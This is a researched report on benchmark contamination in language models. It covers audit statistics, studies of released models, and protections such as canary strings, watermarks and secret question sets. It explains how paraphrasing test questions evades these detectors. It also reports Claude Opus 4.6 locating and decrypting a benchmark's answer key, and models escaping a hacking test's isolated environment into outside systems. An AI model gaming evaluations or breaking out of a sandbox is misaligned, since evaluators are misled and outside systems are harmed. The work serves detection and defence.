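A developer may not need to teach the model anything general if the gap is small enough to pass for chance. Suppose a model has accuracy $p_1$ on $n_1$ benchmark questions and $p_2$ on $n_2$ comparison questions. If the two sets are independent, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it is larger than about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

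With 500 questions in each set and accuracy near 50%, the threshold is 6.2 points. The table lists the thresholds for other numbers of questions.

| Questions in each set | Smallest significant difference at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 125 | 12.4 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points |

A model whose true gap is exactly 6.2 points would still pass about half the time, because chance makes the measured gap smaller as often as larger. With 500 questions in each set, the true gap must be about 9 points for an 80% chance of detection. The 6.2-point threshold falls when scores are very high or very low. It is 3.7 points at 90% accuracy, but a model that accurate also has less room to gain from contamination.

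By this formula, the 5-point difference between the seen and unseen halves of ZebraLogic after training on exact copies is not significant. Spiesberger and colleagues report standard errors of 1.6 points for the two scores, which would make it significant, but those errors fit all 1,000 puzzles and not the 500 in each half. (The formula is slightly too strict here, since they averaged eight answers to each puzzle.)

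They could detect a 10-point lead on only 125 murder mysteries because they gave the same questions to a clean and a contaminated version of each model. This removes the variation from some questions being harder than others. A tester of a released model usually has no clean version, but can get part of the benefit by pairing each benchmark question with a rewritten one. If the model gets exactly one of the two right in 20% of 500 pairs, the threshold is about 4 points. This works only if the rewritten questions are as hard as the originals. Using reference models to correct for a difference in difficulty, as ConStat does, adds uncertainty.

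Gaps of this size matter on leaderboards. On MMLU, where the newer models led by an average of 7 points, adjusting for training on the test task moved the 56 models by an average of 4.8 places in the ranking, and one of them by 16. ConStat missed one contaminated model in its control study, but Dekoninck and colleagues considered that model's inflation of about 5 points relatively small and concluded that the test was not missing any major contamination. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch models with grossly inflated scores, but a 5-point difference could easily determine which of several similar models ranks first.

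A tester can lower the threshold by writing more comparison questions, but the benchmark's fixed size limits how far it can fall. With 500 benchmark questions at 50% accuracy, the threshold would still be 4.4 points even with unlimited comparison questions. Combining several benchmarks helps if the developer has contaminated all of them. Ten benchmarks of 500 questions each, with equally large comparison sets, would lower the threshold for the average gap to about 2 points. If only one of the ten is contaminated, however, averaging divides its gap by ten.

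## Audits of released models

Testers rarely know what data a released model was trained on, so they can't directly check their conclusions about contamination. They can look for other explanations of a suspicious result and see whether a second detection method leads to the same conclusion.

### Scores that don't carry over to new questions

In 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues ran ConStat on about 40 released models. The test predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on similar questions and measures how far the actual score exceeds the prediction. The table lists their main findings from comparisons with newly written questions. The last column gives a one-sided 95% lower bound for each estimate.

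| Model | Benchmark | Score | Excess, in points | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 70B (chat) | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Yi-34B | HellaSwag | 86.2% | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Yi-34B | ARC-Challenge | 64.0% | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Three leaderboard models | GSM8K | 74.5–74.7% | 7.2–7.6 | 2.7–3.2 |

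Meta itself reported that Llama 2 was contaminated on HellaSwag, which supports the audit's finding. Dekoninck and colleagues found no contamination report for Llama 3 or Mistral 7B.

The three leaderboard models were the top 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, in May 2024. Dekoninck and colleagues put the models' excess on GSM8K at about 9 points in the main text, but the detailed results give the lower figures above. The three models' scores differed by less than 0.2 points on each of three benchmarks, so they may be closely related rather than independent cases. The excess also doesn't show that anyone trained them on test questions. The leaderboard ranked thousands of models, and many developers merged existing models and chose the settings that scored best. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that this selection could explain the inflated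 scores.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write the comparison questions for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on the resulting set, GSM1K, which has 1,205 problems modeled on GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to write new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers differed, which left 1,419 of 2,108. After a further quality review, the team selected problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

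To check whether GSM1K was comparable to GSM8K, the team showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1K problem. They picked out the GSM1K problem 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In another check, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1K problems in 15 minutes. This suggests that GSM1K isn't much harder, but a test of so few people could easily miss a small difference. The team also tested models from before GSM8K, but one, GPT-2 XL, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its result is little help in comparing their difficulty.

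Yi-6B-Chat had the largest gap, scoring 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1K. Of the 63 models in the main results, 22 had a gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If no model had a real gap, about three would be expected to have one that large. The strongest models had almost no gap. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1K, and Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher on the new problems in GSM1K than on GSM8K.

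Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for this. The developers of the strongest models may have filtered their data more carefully, or these models may solve new problems so well that having seen the old ones hardly matters. They lean towards the second because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

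ConStat and GSM1K agree only roughly on the models that both covered.

| Model | ConStat's excess on GSM8K | GSM8K score minus GSM1K score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Yi-34B | about 4 points | 3.5 points (chat version) |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Phi-2 | not significant | 6.3 points |

Mistral 7B scored 39% on GSM8K in both studies, so their disagreement comes from the comparison questions or from ConStat's correction for difficulty. With this many questions, the 2.7-point gap has a 95% interval from about −1 to 6 points. A true inflation of about 5 points would fit both results.

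The disagreement about Phi-2 may come from ConStat's reference models. Two of them, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, themselves had gaps of 5 and 6 points on GSM1K, which would hide part of Phi-2's excess.

### Gaps with other causes

Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 36 points higher than ConStat predicted from its performance on MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues attributed the gap to the answer format, and Phi-2's score on GSM1K, which it can't have trained on, supports that explanation. If the gap measured contamination, Phi-2 should have solved only about 22% of GSM1K, but it solved 50.4%. StableLM-2 Zephyr, a 3-billion-parameter model, had an even larger gap of 49 points between its GSM8K score and the prediction from MathQA.

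The wording of the prompt can also affect whether an audit suggests contamination. With the GSM1K study's standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1K, which suggests no contamination. With another prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 69.6% on GSM1K, 6.4 points higher on GSM8K. The automatic marking probably rejected many answers to the first prompt because of their format. The second result is more informative, but the model's disclosed training on GSM8K's official *training* questions could produce such a gap even if the model never saw the test questions.

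Zhang and colleagues compared each model's gap with the probability it assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. The rank correlation was 0.36, so models with larger gaps tended to assign the text a higher probability, but there were clear exceptions. A version of Mistral 7B had one of the largest gaps, 7.2 points, yet assigned the questions a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with Math-Shepherd, a method that uses a second model, called a reward model, to score each reasoning step. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about correct GSM8K solutions even if the questions never entered the training data.

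The Llemma models are an exception of the opposite kind. Their published training data contained a few GSM8K examples, and the models gave the test questions a high probability, but they had almost no score gap. A likelihood test and a comparison of scores can therefore give different results without either being wrong, because a model may have seen questions that did little to raise its score.

### Questions that a model can complete from memory

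The strongest evidence that particular test questions were in a released model's training data comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, but did little for Llama models.

Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. In one example, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the original question, about which roots of $2^{24}$ are whole numbers, and then the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question. The table shows the share of questions that each model completed exactly.

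| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Skill at mathematics can't explain these results, because it doesn't help a model guess how the rest of a question is worded. The newer benchmarks are a good control, because if the endings of competition problems were easy to predict, the Qwen models should have completed the text of some AIME 2025 problems too.

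Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison is less convincing because the Llama model answered only 1.6% correctly even when given the whole question. Its chat version correctly answered 43.6% of the whole questions and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so a model can apparently guess some answers without the full question.

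Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by bringing out memorised answers. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in ways other than being new to the models.

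The test gave a similar result for the newer Qwen3 models, but only before the final stages of training. The 8-billion-parameter base model completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions exactly, and its chat version only 5.8%. For the 14-billion-parameter models, the figures were 43.6% and 7.4%. The later training may have weakened the models' memory of the questions, or chat models may be less likely to continue an unfinished question. Either way, a tester with only the chat version would have had little reason to suspect contamination.

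The Zero-CoT Probe is a second check, which compares a model's immediate answers to the original questions with its immediate answers to renumbered versions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* reports the probe's results for two Qwen models and two closed OpenAI models. The table gives the range of the probe's confidence score, $C$, where 0.5 means no evidence of contamination and 1 is the maximum. The output-based measures are accuracy and consistency.

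| Model | GSM8K, outputs | GSM8K, probabilities | MATH-500, outputs | MATH-500, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.62–0.82 | 0.82–0.998 | 0.50–0.52 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen3 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.51–0.72 | above 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79–0.86 | – | 0.98–0.99 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.51–0.55 | – | 0.52–0.55 | – |

On MATH-500, the probability measures and the completion test both indicate that both Qwen families were trained on the questions. The output-based measures detected almost none of this for Qwen2.5-Math, which scored 34.0% on the original questions and 32.4% on the renumbered ones. Yet the base version of this model can complete more than half of the questions from memory.

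### Verdicts on closed models

This failure matters for GPT-5.1 because testers of closed models had only the output-based measures, so a $C$ near 0.5 is weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated. The researchers who built the probe have no independent evidence of why GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-4o, and they state that the comparison is not a claim about GPT-5.1's training data.

The researchers consider GPT-4o contaminated on both benchmarks. The evidence is much stronger for MATH-500, where the model scored 38.0% on the original questions and 32.9% on the renumbered ones (*p* is about 0.0008 by the probe's formula). On GSM8K, it scored 55.7% and 53.0% (*p* is about 0.015). That evidence is not very strong, because this is one of 24 results and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests.

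GSM1K showed no inflation of GPT-4o's GSM8K score, which doesn't contradict the probe. GPT-4o may have trained on GSM8K questions, but its score could still reflect its ability, because it solved 93% of the new problems with written reasoning.

### Accusations, denials and a benchmark that OpenAI abandoned

The best-known public accusation concerns Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes an unverified online post by someone who claimed to be resigning from the project. According to the post, managers suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into the later stages of training to make the results look acceptable. The quoted passage doesn't mention paraphrasing.

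Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said claims that the company had trained on test sets were "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. VentureBeat reported that he blamed the mixed quality users had noticed on bugs from a hurried release.

A separate complaint was that Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4 in LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta told reporters that this version was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules didn't forbid this and that Meta had labelled the model experimental, but that readers weren't told the results did not apply to the public version. Yann LeCun later admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His admission also concerns which model Meta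 tested, and it doesn't settle whether anyone trained Llama 4 on test questions.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had introduced in August 2024, partly because it considered the benchmark increasingly contaminated by training on the published solutions. The other reason was faulty tests. According to the Chinese version of the announcement, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

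The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that was trained on the published solution has an advantage over one that works out its own.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but later estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's problems were also broken. A model may therefore score lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified because more of the problems are faulty, so the difference in scores does not measure contamination.

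Developers could answer some of these doubts by disclosing what they found in their training data, as Meta did for Llama 2 and NVIDIA did for its recent models, but these disclosures would not cover contamination that their filters missed.

### Why an audit can't establish intent

None of these audits, accusations or company statements confirms that a developer deliberately trained a released model on paraphrased test questions. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because paraphrasing is meant to evade audits, and completion tests such as the one on Qwen2.5 check for exact wording.

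Even a correct finding of contamination doesn't show how the questions got into the data. Wu and colleagues suppose that Qwen2.5's contamination was accidental, because public code repositories contain the benchmark problems and their solutions, but deliberate copying could have produced the same result.

To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence of what people decided, such as internal messages, instructions to contractors or verifiable testimony. The training data might help in an extreme case, such as a file with a paraphrase of every question in a benchmark, which would be hard to explain as an accident. A few paraphrases scattered through a web crawl could easily be accidental.

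## Protecting the benchmark: planted marks, secret questions and fresh questions

An audit begins after the developer has trained the model, when outsiders can no longer see most of the evidence. Benchmark creators can act earlier by planting marks in the questions before publishing them, keeping the questions secret, or regularly writing new ones. Most of these measures guard against careless developers, and some fail if someone rewords the questions.

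### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that should appear only in a benchmark's files and in texts about it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Developers were supposed to drop any document that contained the string from their training data. Many later benchmarks built their own strings around the BIG-bench one so that existing filters would catch them too.

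The string can also reveal contamination, because a model can reproduce it only after training on text that contained it. The post names GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that reproduced it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes that Google probably trained Gemini 3 on a broad set of benchmark data. This is possible, but a model can also learn the string from blog posts about AI evaluation, without seeing any test questions. Google filters for the text of benchmark questions rather than for canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method, because it also catches copies that lack the string.

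A canary string marks a document rather than the individual questions in it, so the string is lost when someone copies a question into a forum post or a language model rewrites one. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.5, even though the company had removed documents containing canary strings and used two kinds of overlap filter. Its staff noticed that the model sometimes gave the right answer to an AIME question after faulty reasoning. In one case, the model had to add the numerator and denominator of a fraction. It arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but gave the sum as 237, the correct answer to the question. A search of the training data found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models.

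Anthropic asks benchmark creators to attach canary strings to their questions, and asks people who publish models' responses to include them too. This would help developers who want clean data, though *Excess Separability* notes that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no canary strings. A developer who wants to train on the questions can delete the string.

### The order of the questions

The order test of Oren and colleagues checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. If the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions at random before publishing them, the test guarantees that a tester who flags models only when $p$ is below 0.01 will wrongly flag at most about 1% of clean models, whatever their design or training.

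To see how much contamination is needed for detection, the researchers trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets. They had shuffled the questions in each set so that the order carried no meaning. The seven sets that occurred at least ten times in the training data all had *p*-values below $10^{-10}$. The three sets that occurred once had *p*-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test missed them. In further runs, the test was reliable only for sets that occurred about four times or more.

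The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If a file groups its questions by topic, for example, even a clean model may assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files were ordered in a meaningful way, and they ask benchmark creators to shuffle their questions and state that they have done so. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to 7-billion-parameter models on multilingual benchmarks and found contamination in all but one of them. The guarantee applies to those results only if the benchmarks' creators had shuffled the questions.

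Shuffling the questions is enough to defeat this test, and a developer who rewrites them one at a time and mixes them with other data will probably destroy their order without meaning to.

### Watermarked wording

A watermark puts the mark in the choice of words. In the method of Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, the creators have a language model rewrite every question before publication. At each step, a program combines a secret key with the previous two tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, so that the probability of token $i$ becomes

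$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i + \delta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j + \delta g_j}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's original score for the token and $g_i$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. If a green word and a red word were equally likely before, $\delta = 2$ makes the green one 7.4 times as likely as the red one. About half the tokens in ordinary text are green, compared with up to 80% in the most strongly marked questions. Llama models scored about the same on the marked version of ARC-Easy as on the original.

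To test a suspect model, the tester feeds it the marked questions and records which token it considers most probable at each point. A clean model should choose green tokens half the time. If $s$ of $N$ predictions are green, then

$$p = \sum_{i=s}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, 2^{-N}.$$

A slight preference for green tokens is enough to detect contamination if the benchmark is long. In one contaminated model, only 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, but the *p*-value was about $10^{-39}$. With the same share of green tokens in 1,000 predictions, the *p*-value would be about 0.03.

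Sander and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens and added three marked benchmarks to the training data 4, 8 or 16 times. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points and the *p*-value.

| Times added | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 ($p = 0.001$) | 3.1 ($p = 0.06$) | 5.1 ($p = 2 \times 10^{-6}$) |
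| 8 | 9.5 ($p = 3 \times 10^{-6}$) | 9.9 ($p = 3 \times 10^{-5}$) | 10.2 ($p < 10^{-12}$) |
| 16 | 18.2 ($p < 10^{-12}$) | 24.9 ($p < 10^{-12}$) | 23.5 ($p < 10^{-12}$) |

The team's headline result is a *p*-value of 0.001 for a 5-point gain on ARC-Easy (4.3 in the table, rounded up). Few detectors work on gains this small. However, the test needs the model's token predictions, so the company behind a closed model would have to run it.

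Sander and colleagues designed the method to detect accidental contamination. They acknowledge that a developer could evade it by rewording the questions or by training only on the answers. Honest developers often train only on the answers during supervised fine-tuning, so the method could miss their contamination too.

### What editing does to a watermark

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on full paraphrases of marked questions. The closest is in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, where Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) made lighter edits to marked questions and then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on them. They compared the watermark of Sander and colleagues with two other marks.

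In their own method, the researchers choose 250 random pairs of common words and edit the benchmark so that the two words of each pair appear in the same question more often. They then ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and check whether it combines the chosen words more often than other pairs. The test needs only the model's outputs, and choosing the pairs at random guarantees a limit on false alarms. When the marked text was not edited further, the test found the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. When marked text made up only 0.7% of the training data, the test still worked on the two larger models but not on the two smaller ones.

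The other mark comes from *STAMP Your Content* (2025). The benchmark's creators make several marked rewordings of it, publish one and keep the others private. A model has probably trained on the published version if it assigns that version an unusually high probability compared with the private ones.

The table gives *p*-values before and after Huang and colleagues replaced some of the words with synonyms.

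| Benchmark | Rate of replacement | Watermark | Word pairs | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 20% | $8 \times 10^{-9}$ → 0.046 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ → 0.0007 | 0.044 → 0.093 |
| ARC-Challenge | 20% | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ → 0.002 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ → 0.001 | 0.004 → 0.009 |
| ARC-Easy | 30% | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ → 0.0008 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ → 0.002 | 0.007 → 0.030 |

The watermark was by far the strongest mark before editing and lost the most strength. This is expected from its design, because a token keeps its mark only if it and the two tokens before it are unchanged. If an editor changes 20% of tokens at random, about $0.8^3 = 51\%$ of the marks survive. If a paraphrase changes half the tokens, 12.5% survive. The values after editing are rough, because each is an average over five edited versions and a single weak result can dominate it.

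Huang and colleagues don't claim that their mark would survive complete rewriting, and they cite earlier work showing that no watermark is guaranteed to survive it. Further training on unmarked text weakens a mark less than rewriting does. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), a second round of fine-tuning on such text raised the average p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still very strong evidence.

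### Marks in the answers

A mark in the answers might survive when a developer rewords the questions. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes fake questions into the benchmark. Each contains one of several odd phrases, such as an invitation to trust your intuition, and its official answer is the option that the benchmark's creators randomly assigned to that phrase. A model trained on the benchmark learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears.

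With eight phrases and ten answer options, a clean model has a one-in-ten chance of favouring the right option for each phrase. The probability that it matches at least seven of the eight is

$$8 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9 + 0.1^8 = 7.3 \times 10^{-7},$$

or 0.000073%. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a marked part of MMLU-Pro. All of them matched at least seven phrases, while no clean model matched more than one. The tester needs only the models' answers.

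These models trained on the questions as published. A paraphrase could easily drop or change the unusual phrase, because the question doesn't need it. A developer who has a strong model write new solutions would probably replace or discard the wrong answers too. Cheng and colleagues concede that developers might remove the marks, but argue that this extra step would make cheating harder.

Answers can also be watermarked if they are long enough. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that watermarks in one model's written reasoning carried over to a second model trained on that reasoning. A benchmark that publishes worked solutions could watermark them, but this would detect only developers who train on those solutions instead of producing their own.

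Another idea is to mark a text by its meaning, for instance by adding a distinctive claim that a paraphrase would keep. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a simulated AUROC of 86% after full paraphrasing for a set that combines such marks with other kinds. The simulation drew numbers from assumed distributions and trained no model, so it is not evidence that the marks survive. It would also be hard to add an invented claim to a test question without changing what the question asks.

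None of these marks can protect a benchmark that is already public, because the creators have to add them before release.

### Secret questions

A developer can't paraphrase a question it has never seen. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, keeps all its scored questions secret and publishes only unscored samples. *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer architecture, gives access to users who accept its conditions, encrypts the answer files, and holds back another set of questions for checking leaderboard entries. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has 120 fully private tasks and 120 "semi-private" ones.

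The semi-private tasks exist because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. *TRUCE* (2024) points out that even a well-meaning company may struggle to recognise benchmark questions in its users' data and keep them out of training. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, requires companies to agree not to retain the questions. It still expects some leakage over time and releases a new edition about once a year.

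In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) urged testers to refuse to evaluate closed models without a way to exclude the questions from training. They also proposed encrypting public test files so that web crawlers would collect only unreadable text. Both proposals assume that developers cooperate. Encryption prevents accidental contamination, but anyone with the key can decrypt the file and paraphrase its contents. Models can sometimes decrypt test files too. According to pkm-wiki.pages.dev's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of a report by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed in two runs which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it.

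Researchers can also leak questions by publishing what models wrote about them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that took care not to store the questions of a restricted benchmark. A check before release still found 5,669 matches with the questions across 198 files, because the models had repeated them in their chains of thought. The check detected shared runs of words, so it would have missed any question a model had paraphrased, and publishing the models' reasoning could leak such paraphrases by accident.

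Google tried a technical solution in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a protected computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the questions came from unpublished sets held by MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. If this method becomes common, testers would no longer have to rely on a company's promise to delete their questions.

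Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways information can inflate a score and argue that a secret test set prevents only one of them, which is training on the questions themselves in any wording. The model may still have trained on the documents from which the creators wrote the questions, on later news that reveals the answer to a forecasting question, or on many questions built to the same pattern. It may also find the answer during the test.

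The main problem with publishing one part of a benchmark and keeping another secret is that the two parts share a pattern. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on one half of the MuSR murder mysteries can raise the score just as much on the other half, so comparing scores on a public and a secret half would not have revealed the training. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, unless the creators let an independent auditor inspect the secret part.

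### Fresh questions

A question written after a model's training data ends can't be in that data, and neither can a paraphrase of it, so the 2025 edition of AIME could serve as a clean control in the audit of Qwen2.5. The protection doesn't last, and the AIME question that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly after faulty reasoning came from the same edition.

A high score on fresh questions is good evidence of ability. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 69.3% for its predecessor. The exam took place after the newer model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised those problems, though it may well have been trained on problems from earlier olympiads.

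A low score on fresh questions is harder to interpret, because the new edition may be more difficult. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, one entry scored 53.5% on private tasks from the first edition. A year later, the winning entry scored 24% on the second edition. Both sets of tasks were private, so leaked questions probably don't explain the drop. To measure contamination, a tester needs either questions of equal difficulty or a correction like ConStat's, which uses other models' scores.

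Writing equally hard questions is expensive. GSM1K cost Scale AI roughly $150 per problem, even though the problems were only school arithmetic. Replacing a benchmark's questions every few months repeats this expense, and scores from different editions aren't directly comparable unless testers rerun the older models.

A developer can also train on paraphrases of all the questions from earlier editions, and if the new questions follow the same pattern, the score on them may rise too. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to decide in advance on changes that shouldn't affect a capable model, such as new names and numbers, and to report scores with and without those changes. The comparison can show that a model relies on familiar details, but a model that has learned the whole question type will pass.

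Fresh questions also need protection while the test is running, because an AI agent with web access can look up a benchmark published after its training ended. Cutting off the network normally prevents this, but Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models escaped the isolated environment of a hacking test and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the escape gave them access to an answer key.

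### More access for testers

Some proposals would give testers the comparison material they usually lack. *Excess Separability* recommends that creators set aside a random share of the questions before release and either publish them later or give them only to testers who promise not to share them. Because the split is random, the two sets should be equally hard, and a model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it. This can work even if the developer used paraphrases. For Phi-2 trained on paraphrases in the Evasive Augmentation Learning experiments, the comparison would have shown an average gap of about 9 points, but no gap on the murder mysteries. The reserved questions also have to stay secret, like the reference questions of the Zero-CoT Probe.

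The researchers who studied contaminated reasoning models suggest that developers also release versions of a model from different stages of training. If scores on one benchmark jumped suddenly between two versions, testers would know which stage to examine, but a developer could release only versions that look harmless.

Angulo and colleagues propose a standard form for testers to record which routes of contamination they have ruled out for each published score. Testers can also answer "unknown". Two outside reviewers applied the form to 41 existing documents and found none that addressed all five routes. The reviewers often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the form probably needs clearer definitions before testers can rely on it.

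Searching the training data would give the most direct evidence. Anthropic's staff found the rephrased AIME questions by following up a suspicious answer in the training data, which no outsider could have done. An independent auditor with the same access could use a language model to look for paraphrases that overlap filters miss. Companies are reluctant to show their data to outsiders, but the protected environment in Google's pilot might in principle let an auditor search it without taking a copy. The auditor would also need proof that the data was complete, since a developer could leave out a file of paraphrased questions it had trained on.
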